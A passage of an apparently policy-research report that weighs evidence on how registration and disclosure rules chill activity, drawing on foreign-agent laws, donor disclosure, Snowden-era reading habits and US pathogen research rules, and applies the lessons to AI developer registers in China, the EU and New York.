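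Russia's foreign agent law is the best test of a label's effect because it left foreign funding legal. But listed groups also faced audits and fines, and prosecutors had inspected hundreds of nonprofits in the spring of 2013, before any group was on the register. Most of the directors who closed their groups told Human Rights Watch that they were refusing the stigma, though some may have closed because of the fines and preferred to cite principle.

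The Russian public seems to care about the label less than the groups do. Meduza's *Polling shows that Russians just don't care about 'foreign agent' designations* (2021) reports a survey by the Levada Center, an independent pollster, in which 65% of respondents did not know that the state kept a list of foreign-agent media. By November 2023, 36% told the Levada Center they would think worse of someone on the list, up from 26% two years earlier. In an October 2025 poll by the state pollster VCIOM, reported by the state news agency TASS, 30% said the term stirred negative emotions. Russians may be careful about what they tell pollsters, and the ministry has listed the Levada Center too. Even so, these polls suggest that a large majority does not openly express a negative view of the label.

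The damage came mostly through a smaller number of people with something to lose, such as advertisers. Meduza, a news site run from Latvia, lost most of its advertisers after the ministry listed it in April 2021, and had to ask its readers for donations. An advertiser may leave because it worries about how officials will treat Meduza's business partners, even if it doesn't believe that Meduza works for a foreign power. In a preregistered American experiment, tags marking tweets as coming from state media had no effect on whether people believed false claims, apparently because few people noticed the tags. Even when readers overlook a label, it can still drive away customers whose lawyers check the list.

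The duty to file reports is harder to judge. According to Amnesty International USA, Ethiopia's regulator reported closing at least 1,504 organisations in July 2024 for failing to submit annual reports. The liberal 2019 law then in force did not ban foreign money or impose a label. Some of the organisations were probably defunct, as in India, but the closures show that routine paperwork can become a way to shut groups down when closure is the penalty for a missing report. New York imposes daily fines rather than closure.

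### Experiments on donors who must give their names

American campaign finance rules come closer to disclosure alone. They make donors' names public without giving donors an insulting label or limiting where their money comes from. Donors have still had reason to worry. After California voted to ban same-sex marriage in 2008, a website called Eightmaps put the ban's financial supporters on a map, and some of those supporters reported death threats, vandalism and boycotts.

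La Raja (2013), in *Political Participation and Civic Courage*, tested the effect of disclosure in a survey that asked 1,000 American adults how much they would consider giving to a local candidate who shared their views. One randomly chosen group saw only the question. The others also read that donors' names appear on the internet, either for all gifts, for gifts over $50 or for gifts over $100.

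The warnings had no detectable effect on whether people would give, and they affected the amount only among people who read about the $50 threshold. That group offered $48 on average, compared with $101 among people who read no warning. Many chose exactly $25 or $50 instead of $100, which looks like the clustering that economists found among French firms. La Raja concluded that disclosure thresholds should be above $100.

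Privacy concerns alone do not explain these results, however. The group told that every name would be public gave about as much as people who saw no warning, even though it had the strongest reason to hold back. La Raja suggests that mentioning a specific number may have been a stronger cue, in which case some people may have typed $50 because they had just read "$50". The donations were also hypothetical.

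The effects were largest among people who said their views were very different from those of their family, colleagues and neighbours. In that group, the share willing to give anything fell by more than 30 percentage points after the warning that all names were public. But the group had only 111 respondents, split among four versions of the question. Among past donors in the group, the average gift fell from $174 to $32 at the $50 threshold, a result based on only 27 people. Estimates from groups this small are often much too large.

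La Raja also compared real donations to state legislative candidates in 2009 and 2010. In states that required disclosure of donations starting at $50 or less, small donations to lower-house candidates came to $0.35 per voter, compared with $0.45 in states where disclosure started at about $100. This fits the expectation that disclosure deters small donors, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

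A field experiment during the 2012 presidential campaign supports the finding about political minorities with evidence from actual donations. Two economists wrote to about 92,000 people who had already given to a campaign, varying the letters to make some recipients more aware that neighbours could see their donations. They tracked later gifts in the official records. Supporters of the locally dominant party gave more when they felt visible, and supporters of the other party gave less. According to the Polarization Research Lab's summary of the study, the researchers proposed removing home addresses from the public database or charging a small fee to search it. Visibility can evidently encourage people as well as deter them, so an average across everyone may hide both effects.

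Evidence on ballot campaigns is thinner. In a 2007 survey of residents of six states for the Institute for Justice, which litigates against disclosure laws, more than 80% supported making ballot campaigns reveal their donors, but only about 40% supported publishing their own name, address and donation online. The survey measured opinions, and people often accept rules they dislike.

*Disclosing disclosure* (2014) describes an attempt at a better test, a field experiment that never took place. Congressional candidates in the 2012 elections would have told potential donors that their details would go online, but they were afraid to. This is quite good evidence that politicians expect disclosure to reduce donations, though they might have refused to add any unwelcome sentence to a fundraising letter.

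### Reading Wikipedia after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, that revealed mass monitoring of the internet by the US National Security Agency. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), used the news as a natural experiment. He chose Wikipedia articles on 48 topics, using terms that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, and compared their monthly views before and after June 2013. The Citizen Lab, the Toronto research group where he was a fellow, reported in a notice also titled *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views fell by nearly 30%. They fell more for the topics that people in a separate survey had rated most sensitive.

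Reading an encyclopedia is lawful and nobody threatened the readers, so this is one of the few measurements of people giving up something harmless. The timing weakens the evidence, because interest in terrorism follows the news and some decline was likely by the summer after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. The larger fall for sensitive topics makes that explanation less convincing, but does not rule it out.

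Other researchers found smaller effects. The economist Catherine Tucker and the privacy campaigner Alex Marthews examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries and found that searches people thought might get them into trouble with the American government fell by only a few per cent. Sören Preibusch, a computer scientist, studied web searches and the use of privacy tools after the same revelations and found that interest in privacy rose briefly and then returned to normal. His result does not directly contradict Penney's, because someone can avoid an article on explosives without installing new software, but it counts against the idea that the news changed most people's habits. In a 2015 Pew survey, about a third of the Americans who had heard of the revelations said they had changed how they used the phone or internet, according to a news article reposted by the blog Strategic Study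 India (2016). People tend to overstate such changes.

Penney later asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to several imagined situations, including a new law against some kinds of online speech, government monitoring and a personal legal notice. About six in ten said monitoring would make them less likely to write about certain subjects. His ranking of threats, in which a statute chills speech least and a personal notice most, comes from this survey. The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages because, although people may misjudge how they would behave, they would have to misjudge some threats much more than others to reverse the order.

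A register of AI developers is like a statute to companies that read about it and like a personal notice to the few that receive a letter. Registrants also know exactly what the state collects, whereas the Wikipedia readers could only guess what surveillance collected.

### What nonprofits' testimony about FARA establishes

American nonprofits say that they have withdrawn from lawful work because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). ICNL reports that some have stopped seeking foreign grants. This testimony establishes that this chilling effect exists. Even one careful organisation turning down a grant for lawful work after its lawyer read the Act would be enough to show that FARA burdens people with nothing to hide. The accounts also show how the harm happens, which statistics seldom do.

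Testimony cannot show how common the effect is. If 20 groups report dropping a project, they might be most of the nonprofits with foreign partners and a politically awkward cause, or a tiny share of the thousands that receive foreign money. Groups that looked at the same rules and carried on have no reason to write to Congress, so nobody knows how many there are. Witnesses who want a narrower law will also tend to mention FARA even when other causes, such as a shrinking grant or a departing director, contributed to ending a project. Testimony can also understate the effect, since a group that fears attention from the Justice Department is unlikely to announce that it has been avoiding foreign partners.

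Norway's aid agency, which appears to be the funder in the 2020 advisory opinion about an environmental nonprofit, publishes its grants. Researchers could check whether its grants to American organisations fell after that opinion became public, compared with grants to similar organisations in Canada or Britain. The study would need to allow for changes in Norwegian priorities, but it would be much better evidence than anecdotes.

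### From activists to AI developers

Most of the differences between the people in these studies and AI companies make the companies harder to deter. Ethiopia's international NGOs are the closest comparison to a large company in these studies. They faced the same ban on foreign-funded rights work as local groups with foreign money, but only four of 266 left the register. They had lawyers, reserves and other permitted work to move into. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue has far more of all three, and if it were deterred, it would be giving up its main business rather than a politically awkward sideline.

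Companies are vulnerable through their customers, as Meduza was. New York's term, "large frontier developer", has no such history, and the companies it describes already advertise the size of their models. The people a company names as contacts may be more reluctant to be listed. Brendan Eich resigned as chief executive of Mozilla in 2014 after protests over his $1,000 donation to the campaign against same-sex marriage in California. An ordinary disclosure rule had made the donation public. A safety engineer named on a public register could become a target for people angry about AI. New York could reduce that risk by keeping the contacts' names confidential.

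University laboratories are in between. The university has a compliance office, but one professor usually decides whether to start a project, and gains little from it beyond a paper. The studies of NGOs, donors and readers do not include anyone in that position.

Volunteers who build and publish open models resemble La Raja's small donors and Penney's readers much more closely. They have no lawyer, many use pseudonyms, and they can stop at any time. Current thresholds exclude them, since 10^26 operations cost far more than a volunteer project can spend. For supporters of a registry, this largely answers the objection, because the large deterrent effects come from funding bans and hostile governments, disclosure alone has small average effects, and the people most easily deterred would not have to register.

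Opponents can reply that the Russian register also began with a narrow group, politically active nonprofits with foreign money, and expanded over ten years to cover anyone whom officials considered to be under foreign influence. American courts and elections make such an expansion much less likely, but a legislature could still lower a compute threshold after an accident without first finding out what volunteers would do.

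La Raja's experiment would be easy to adapt for that purpose. Researchers could ask people who publish open models what they plan to release next, and tell a random half that models above a certain size will require a public filing with the developer's legal name. Many of these people publish on the same few websites, so the researchers could then check what they later released.

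## What happened to research under dual-use and pathogen rules

Scientists who work with dangerous germs have faced registration rules since 1997. They resemble AI researchers more than charities or campaign donors do, since most of them work in institutions with compliance offices and spend years on technical projects. Researchers have also compared the output of scientists covered by the rules with that of similar scientists who were not, which almost nobody has done for nonprofits.

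### From shipping records to a ban on funding

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. No law barred the purchase, but the supplier sold only to laboratories, so he faxed it false details on forged letterhead. Its staff became suspicious when he called to complain about slow delivery and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), who recounts the case in *Pathogen Security*, worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and helped lead the committee that designed the government's response.

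The resulting scheme, which began in April 1997, required laboratories to register only if they sent or received a listed germ or toxin, called a "select agent". After the anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the anthrax bacterium. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that kept old stocks and shipped nothing did not have to register. In 2002 Congress extended the requirement to laboratories that possessed or used select agents. Staff with access now had to give their fingerprints, and the law barred several groups from access, including fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and nationals of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. By the end of 2012 the programme covered more than 400 facilities and about 13,000 approved people.

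The next rules concerned what scientists did with germs. In 2011 two research teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which alarmed officials because ferrets catch flu much as people do. The government then issued dual-use policies in 2012 and 2014 that applied to seven kinds of experiment with fifteen agents. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, both policies would have covered the bird flu work.

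In October 2014, after a string of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Scientists call these experiments "gain-of-function" research, a term that also covers much harmless laboratory work. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten of them resume. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review panel. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The magazine also reports that the panel never saw the NIH-funded work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan. But Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) notes that experts disagree about whether any of the Wuhan laboratory's work was gain-of-function research.

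A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The evening before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The replacement took more than fourteen months. During that time NIH suspended dozens of grants, and Live Science's *Trump admin wants to curtail 'gain-of-function' research* reports that these included studies the agency's own reviewers had judged safe. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

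The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and can apply to any harmful microbe or biological toxin. It bans federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or widening the range of animals it infects. If a project could meet both conditions, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it.

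Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into these categories, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. This makes the scheme closer to licensing than to registration. For researchers who depend on grants, losing federal money usually ends the project.

### Anthrax and Ebola research before and after 2002

The best study of how registration affected research appeared in 2010 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Dias and colleagues, a team led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University, counted American papers on two listed pathogens, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, before and after the new laws. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium that causes hospital infections. If all of microbiology had become slower or more expensive, research on *Klebsiella* would have been affected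 too.

The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002, whereas a simple chilling effect would have reduced it. But government funding grew much faster, so each million dollars produced fewer papers, according to averages reported by Morse.

| Organism | On the list? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
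| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became less productive, so the rules cannot explain the whole fall. If anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have followed the same trend, productivity fell by an extra factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

Even these smaller figures probably overstate the harm the rules did to research. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research being done, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and high-security experiments. NIH's funding for research on defence against biological attack also rose from tens of millions of dollars a year to well over a billion. Much of that money went into new buildings and into developing vaccines and drugs, which produce fewer papers than basic research. *Klebsiella* research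 had no such increase in funding, so using it as a control accounts for general trends in microbiology but not for the effects of a sudden rise in funding.

Still, the scientists' accounts suggest that part of the burden was real. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some of the scientists Casman interviewed said their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money was paying for guards, cameras and walls. They had to record exact volumes even when moving samples between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that in 1998 she waited about a month for permission to enter the highest-security laboratory. By 2010 new staff waited six to nine months just to start training. Some of that delay came from the Army's own rules, which went further than the law.

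The number of papers rose because money drew scientists in, even though the rules pushed some out. In the payoff model set out earlier, the benefit of doing the work, B, grew faster than the cost of complying, C. New authors entered research on live anthrax and Ebola after the laws passed, and there was no similar influx into *Klebsiella* research. But authors also left more quickly than in the control field. Some may have been graduate students finishing their degrees, so this turnover is weak evidence that the rules drove people away.

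Collaboration did not collapse either. More institutions took part, and the work did not concentrate in a few large laboratories. The data on work with foreign scientists are more mixed, although Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited it. Joint papers with foreign authors increased for Ebola and decreased only for anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. That decrease is hard to attribute to the rules, which weigh most heavily on people who handle the live germ. American scientists may have become nervous about anything connected with anthrax, or foreign groups may have lost interest in the subject once the American money arrived.

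Another limitation of the study is that a scientist who destroyed a collection of samples in 2002 and moved to another subject would appear in the data only as a missing author. Some well-known researchers publicly gave up working with select agents, and the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators had destroyed their collections rather than register. Morse replies that the programme tried to find new homes for unwanted samples, and that nobody knows how many collections would have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

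### What scientists reported in surveys

Surveys can reach people whom publication counts miss, if those people answer. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) describes a questionnaire sent in 2007 to 10,000 life scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Only 1,570 (about 16%) completed it, and the report warns against applying the results to American life scientists in general.

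Of the 1,744 who answered the question about their own behaviour, 260, or 15%, had changed something because they feared that their research could help a bioterrorist. National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, the chapter with the detailed counts, breaks these changes down:

- 156 had limited what they said about their research in conversation
- 72 had decided against working with particular colleagues or students
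- 69 had decided against a specific project or experiment
- 58 had decided not to seek funding for a project
- 49 had moved out of a research area altogether
- 38 had modified a manuscript, and 24 had decided not to submit one

Some scientists gave more than one answer. The percentages are unreliable because people who worry about bioterrorism were more likely to reply. One sign of this is that a quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, although the committee estimated that fewer than a tenth of American life scientists could legally be doing so. Some of them had probably done such work before 2002, or had used toxins in amounts too small for the rules to cover.

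The counts are more useful than the percentages, because even if nobody who ignored the email had changed anything, the 260 people who reported changes would still be 2.6% of the 10,000 emailed. Specialists had expected far fewer. At a 2008 biosecurity meeting in Budapest, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten scientists in the whole United States had made such changes.

The survey asked about fear of misuse, and no federal rules on dual-use research existed in 2007, although the results are often cited as evidence that security rules chill science. Most of these scientists were probably following their own judgement of the danger rather than giving up lawful work for fear of a penalty. If their judgement was good, abandoning some of those 69 projects was a gain. However, the select-agent rules did exist, and 24% of the people who had worked with select agents had made a change, compared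 with 11% of the others. The survey cannot separate the influence of the rules from that of working with something lethal.

Smaller surveys asked about the select-agent rules themselves. In 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select-agent researchers told Sandia National Laboratories that the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research funds on security upgrades. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. Many still feared that accidentally breaking a rule would damage their careers. These answers came from scientists who had stayed in the field, and those who had left might have been more critical of the rules.

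Newer research has mostly addressed other questions. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists at one large research institution, concerns the responsibility they feel for managing risk. The closest thing to an update on the rules is *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), which reports on an October 2024 workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy before it took effect. The participants supported its aims but could not tell what it covered. One asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" or "reasonably". Another said that colleagues were "almost catatonic" because they didn't know how to train people on it. The workshop shows that experts found the wording confusing, but not how many projects the confusion would have stopped, because the organisers chose the participants by invitation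 and the policy never came into full use.

### How a list misses risky work and catches harmless work

A list of organisms is easy to apply because scientists know whether they have plague bacteria in the freezer. But an organism's name is only a proxy for danger, so the list covers some low-risk research and misses some dangerous research.

The fifteen agents in the 2012 policy did not include SARS, MERS or any other coronavirus. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* explains that officials based the list on the select agents they considered most dangerous as weapons. A germ that might cause a pandemic by accident is not necessarily one that a terrorist would choose, so the 2014 pause had to name the coronaviruses separately.

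In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to mousepox, a virus that does not infect people. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice, which suggested a way to make smallpox vaccines fail. Mousepox was not on the list either. Later a team in Canada assembled horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* uses this case to illustrate another gap, since an American drug company paid for the work and the dual-use policies were tied to federal funding. Government now funds less than half of life science research.

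The list also restricted work that posed little danger. The 2005 regulations imposed the same controls on every select agent, although some are much easier to turn into weapons than others. After scientists complained, President Obama ordered officials in 2010 to identify the most dangerous agents, and they put 13 in a top tier with stricter security. Many listed germs also live in American soil and animals, so someone with modest training could collect anthrax outside a registered laboratory. Casadevall and Relman thought controls on such germs might offer a false sense of security.

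Exemptions fail in a similar way. The rules exempted killed anthrax. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army site in Utah had for years been sending other laboratories supposedly dead samples that contained live spores.

Replacing the list with a description of dangerous outcomes fixes some of these problems, but the description is less clear than a list. The 2026 policy would cover a coronavirus, mousepox and also horsepox, because it bans recreating extinct agents. However, one of its seven outcomes is a change in host range, and one of Gillum's participants noted that scientists alter the host range of ordinary laboratory *E. coli* "all the time". The condition about societal consequences should exclude most of that work. For the same reason, Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* exaggerates when it suggests that the 2025 order could stop a high school biology class. Someone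 still has to decide what might have serious consequences, and two careful institutions could disagree. Another participant said that people need a list for guidance but, once they have one, treat everything outside it as acceptable.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even supporters of tighter rules worry about the new wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned against the riskiest flu experiments, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, went further and said the policy was meant to chill all infectious disease research. Nothing in the policy's text supports her claim about intent, but one penalty does make chilling likely, because it is as harsh for honest mistakes as for lies and so gives cautious scientists the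 strongest reason to avoid the work. An institution can lose its funding, and become ineligible for more for up to five years, if its scientists fail to recognise that their work has unexpectedly crossed the policy's threshold.

### When institutions classify themselves

Under all of these dual-use policies, the scientist who wants to do an experiment is the first to decide whether the rules apply. In the 2009 survey, 82 people said their current research involved one of the seven kinds of experiment that federal advisers considered worrying, and about 30% of them also said their research had no dual-use potential. They may have had good reasons, since the advisers meant the seven categories only as a trigger for review. But a scheme that simply asked scientists whether their work was "dual-use" would have missed almost a third of the projects the advisers wanted reviewed.

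*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of staff at American institutions, found that 52% of respondents at government institutions said their workplace did dual-use research of concern, compared with 17% at commercial ones. The share also rose with the size of the biosafety team. Institutions that do risky work may hire more safety staff, or larger teams may find more of the risky work that goes on everywhere. If the second explanation is even partly true, the official record overstates the share of risky research done by careful institutions, and an empty return from a laboratory with one part-time safety officer is little evidence that it does no such research.

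Seniority may also affect compliance. Gillum and colleagues cite research that found high-status professors often resist safety requirements, and a junior compliance officer is badly placed to overrule someone who brings in millions in grants. The 2026 policy's audits of "no" answers are the most promising response to this, because they check the claims that a scientist has a reason to get wrong. The audits may also lead scientists to answer "yes" when they are unsure, because a wrong "no" risks years without funding, while a wrong "yes" means preparing a risk assessment and waiting for a review that should take about 90 days. If many scientists do this, the panel will spend its time on harmless projects.

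### Was the lost research a price worth paying?

Supporters of strict rules can accept most of this evidence and still think the rules are right. A delayed anthrax paper is a small loss compared with an epidemic, and the 2014 pause was meant to stop certain experiments, so counting those as damage assumes the pause was wrong. Researchers may also be able to gain some of the lost knowledge more safely, such as by working with weakened or less dangerous relatives of a virus. Virologists reply that these substitutes often behave differently in the respects that matter, including how well they spread. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, argues that banning research is also dangerous because it leaves the country less prepared for the next outbreak. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*,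 that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead.

Nobody has the numbers needed to settle the disagreement. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year a laboratory worked on a transmissible, virulent flu virus would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths, meaning the deaths in a possible pandemic multiplied by its small probability. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that an accident in a laboratory like his would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Both sides used data on laboratory infections, but they made different assumptions about how much special precautions help. The pause was worth the loss of a few dozen projects if Lipsitch and Inglesby were anywhere near right, but it achieved almost nothing if Fouchier was.

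The available safety figures don't show whether the rules improved security. Between 2004 and 2010 registered laboratories sent the government 727 reports of lost or released select agents, and none involved theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed that package. There are no comparable figures from before the rules, because laboratories had no duty to report then, and thefts and attacks were already very rare in the 1990s. Background checks also do little to stop a trusted insider, and the FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a scientist at an Army laboratory.

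The clearest gain, though modest, is that officials can now look up which laboratories hold anthrax, which the FBI could not do in 2001. Registration alone achieved this. Much of the expense that scientists complained about came from the guards, inventories and clearances that Congress and the agencies added. Dias and colleagues could not separate the cost of registration from the cost of these added duties because both arrived together. A study that did so would be very useful to anyone designing a new register.

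### How far the comparison with AI goes

A training compute threshold works like a pathogen list. Officials cannot check in advance how dangerous a model or pathogen is, so both rely on a proxy that they can check. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations may be more dangerous than one trained with just over that, as mousepox turned out to matter more than some listed pathogens. Both proxies also go out of date, though in different ways, since anthrax remains about as dangerous as it was while the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

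Evo 2, a model trained on DNA and released in 2025, could fall outside both AI laws and pathogen rules. It used roughly a fiftieth of the compute in the New York threshold, and laws on general-purpose models would probably not apply because it is specialised. The 2026 pathogen policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. It applies only once somebody proposes to make the organism that a model has designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor such tools through a new interagency group. Evo 2's developers voluntarily left viruses that infect people out of its training data.

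The evidence on lost research is much harder to apply to AI. The select-agent rules cover hundreds of institutions and thousands of individual scientists, many of them on short grants, and those who find the rules too burdensome can study another bacterium. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they have no comparable alternative. Filing a statement with a state office is also far cheaper than building a guarded laboratory. The fivefold rise in the cost of anthrax papers is a poor guide to the effects of an AI register, but it would be a better one if legislators attached staff vetting and physical security to registration, as Congress did for pathogens in 2002.

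The AI laws have two advantages over the dual-use policies. They apply whoever pays for the work, so private funding does not create a gap like the one that let the horsepox project through. Counting operations also requires less judgement than assessing societal consequences, though developers that count their own operations still classify themselves. But officials have less experience with dangerous AI than with dangerous pathogens. Doctors knew that plague was deadly centuries before anyone put it on a list, whereas legislators chose the threshold of 10^26 operations before any model of that size had caused serious harm. They will have to learn from the models themselves whether that threshold is a good one.

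## AI registers already running in China, the European Union and New York City

Three governments already make companies file or publish information about their AI systems. China has the oldest and largest register. The European Union requires developers of very large models to notify the European Commission, and is setting up a database of AI systems used in sensitive decisions. New York City makes employers publish audits of the software they use to screen job applicants, but keeps no register. Researchers have checked how many employers publish these audits. The schemes differ most in who decides whether the law covers a company.

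### China's register of recommendation algorithms

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began with recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news feed or which driver gets a delivery. Under rules in force since March 2022, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" must file its name, its algorithm's type and purpose, and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. Because providers can file after launch, this is a registration scheme rather than a licensing one.

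The public sees very little of what companies file. In August 2022 the regulator released the first 30 filings, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page of short answers, according to *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022). The filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, says, predictably, that the algorithm adds up scores for searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by a measure of interaction.

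Sheehan and Du then read the user manual for the filing website and found that companies give officials much more than they show the public. Companies are asked to name every training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and provide a security self-assessment. They do not appear to hand over the code itself.

It is less clear that officials could use all this. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms to the regulator using metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan and Du still thought the register was a reasonable start, because officials had previously not known what to ask. That defence depends on the regulator later asking for more, which it did within a year.

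### Filing a generative model in China

In 2023 the regulator extended filing to AI that generates text, images, audio and video, under rules that took effect in August. The rules refer back to the 2022 procedure, but *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a larger change in practice. Its pseudonymous writer, Bit Wise, interviewed Chinese lawyers who guided AI companies through the process between April and June 2024. They said the original algorithm filing was still largely a formality, but officials had added a second, much harder filing for chatbots, image generators and other generative models open to the public.

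For the second filing, a company submits its security self-assessment, its terms of service, the rules it gave its data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives provincial officials accounts to try the model before launch. If the officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The regulator does not publish its tests, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the tests focus on controlling content.

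Scholars have disagreed about whether this is registration or licensing. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. For public chatbots, Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's view, since officials test the model first and can keep it offline. Zhang's description better fits apps that run on a model somebody else has already filed, because these apps now only have to be registered with a local office.

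Nobody outside the government knows how many models officials have kept offline. A company can't formally fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, and the official lists include only models that completed the filing. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36kr estimated that the country had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The other 55% were not all rejected, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch. Bit Wise suggests that some companies might sell to businesses instead of the public, or launch abroad while they wait. Both would be avoidance, but the article gives no example of either.

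### Official counts and penalties in China

China had 1,245 generative AI services filed centrally and 955 apps registered locally by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's newest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 and 435. Companies therefore completed more central filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446).

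Officials have also been accepting services faster, up from about 16 a month in the scheme's first year (about 190 in total) to about 66 a month in September and October 2026 (133 in total). More companies may be applying, or officials may be testing each model less. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was considering full tests for high-risk models only. That August, the regulator's head promised to cut companies' compliance costs.

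The older algorithm register is much larger because its easy filing process applies to more products. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* reports that by April 2025 the register held 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies. Trivium China, the consultancy that compiled the list, warns in *Seeking the next DeepSeek* that it probably contains small errors. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the Chinese and British registers, found that 76% of Chinese registrants had filed only one algorithm. It concludes that most are small, though a large company can also have just one algorithm to file.

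The fines for not filing are low. Under the 2022 rules, officials first issue a warning and order the company to correct the fault. If the company refuses or the offence is serious, they can suspend its updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Under the 2023 rules, they can suspend the service itself, which would worry most companies far more than the fine.

The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules in the first stage of a 2026 campaign. The figure combines missing filings with other offences, such as generating banned content, so it is not a count of evasion.

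The regulator also requires every generative app to show the name and filing number of the model it uses, so users and rivals can easily spot a missing filing. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar rule for Western countries, under which businesses would have to check that a frontier model was registered before using it.

The regulator helped write the rules behind all these duties. China's government has planned a general AI law since 2023 but had not passed one when *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) appeared in October. This helps explain how officials could add a second filing that the rules do not mention. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that practice comes first and formal law-making may follow.

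### The European Union's notification duty

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning broadly that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The main trigger is the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York State's RAISE Act.

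A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they usually know before they cross it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 tell developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so a notification can be due months before the model exists.

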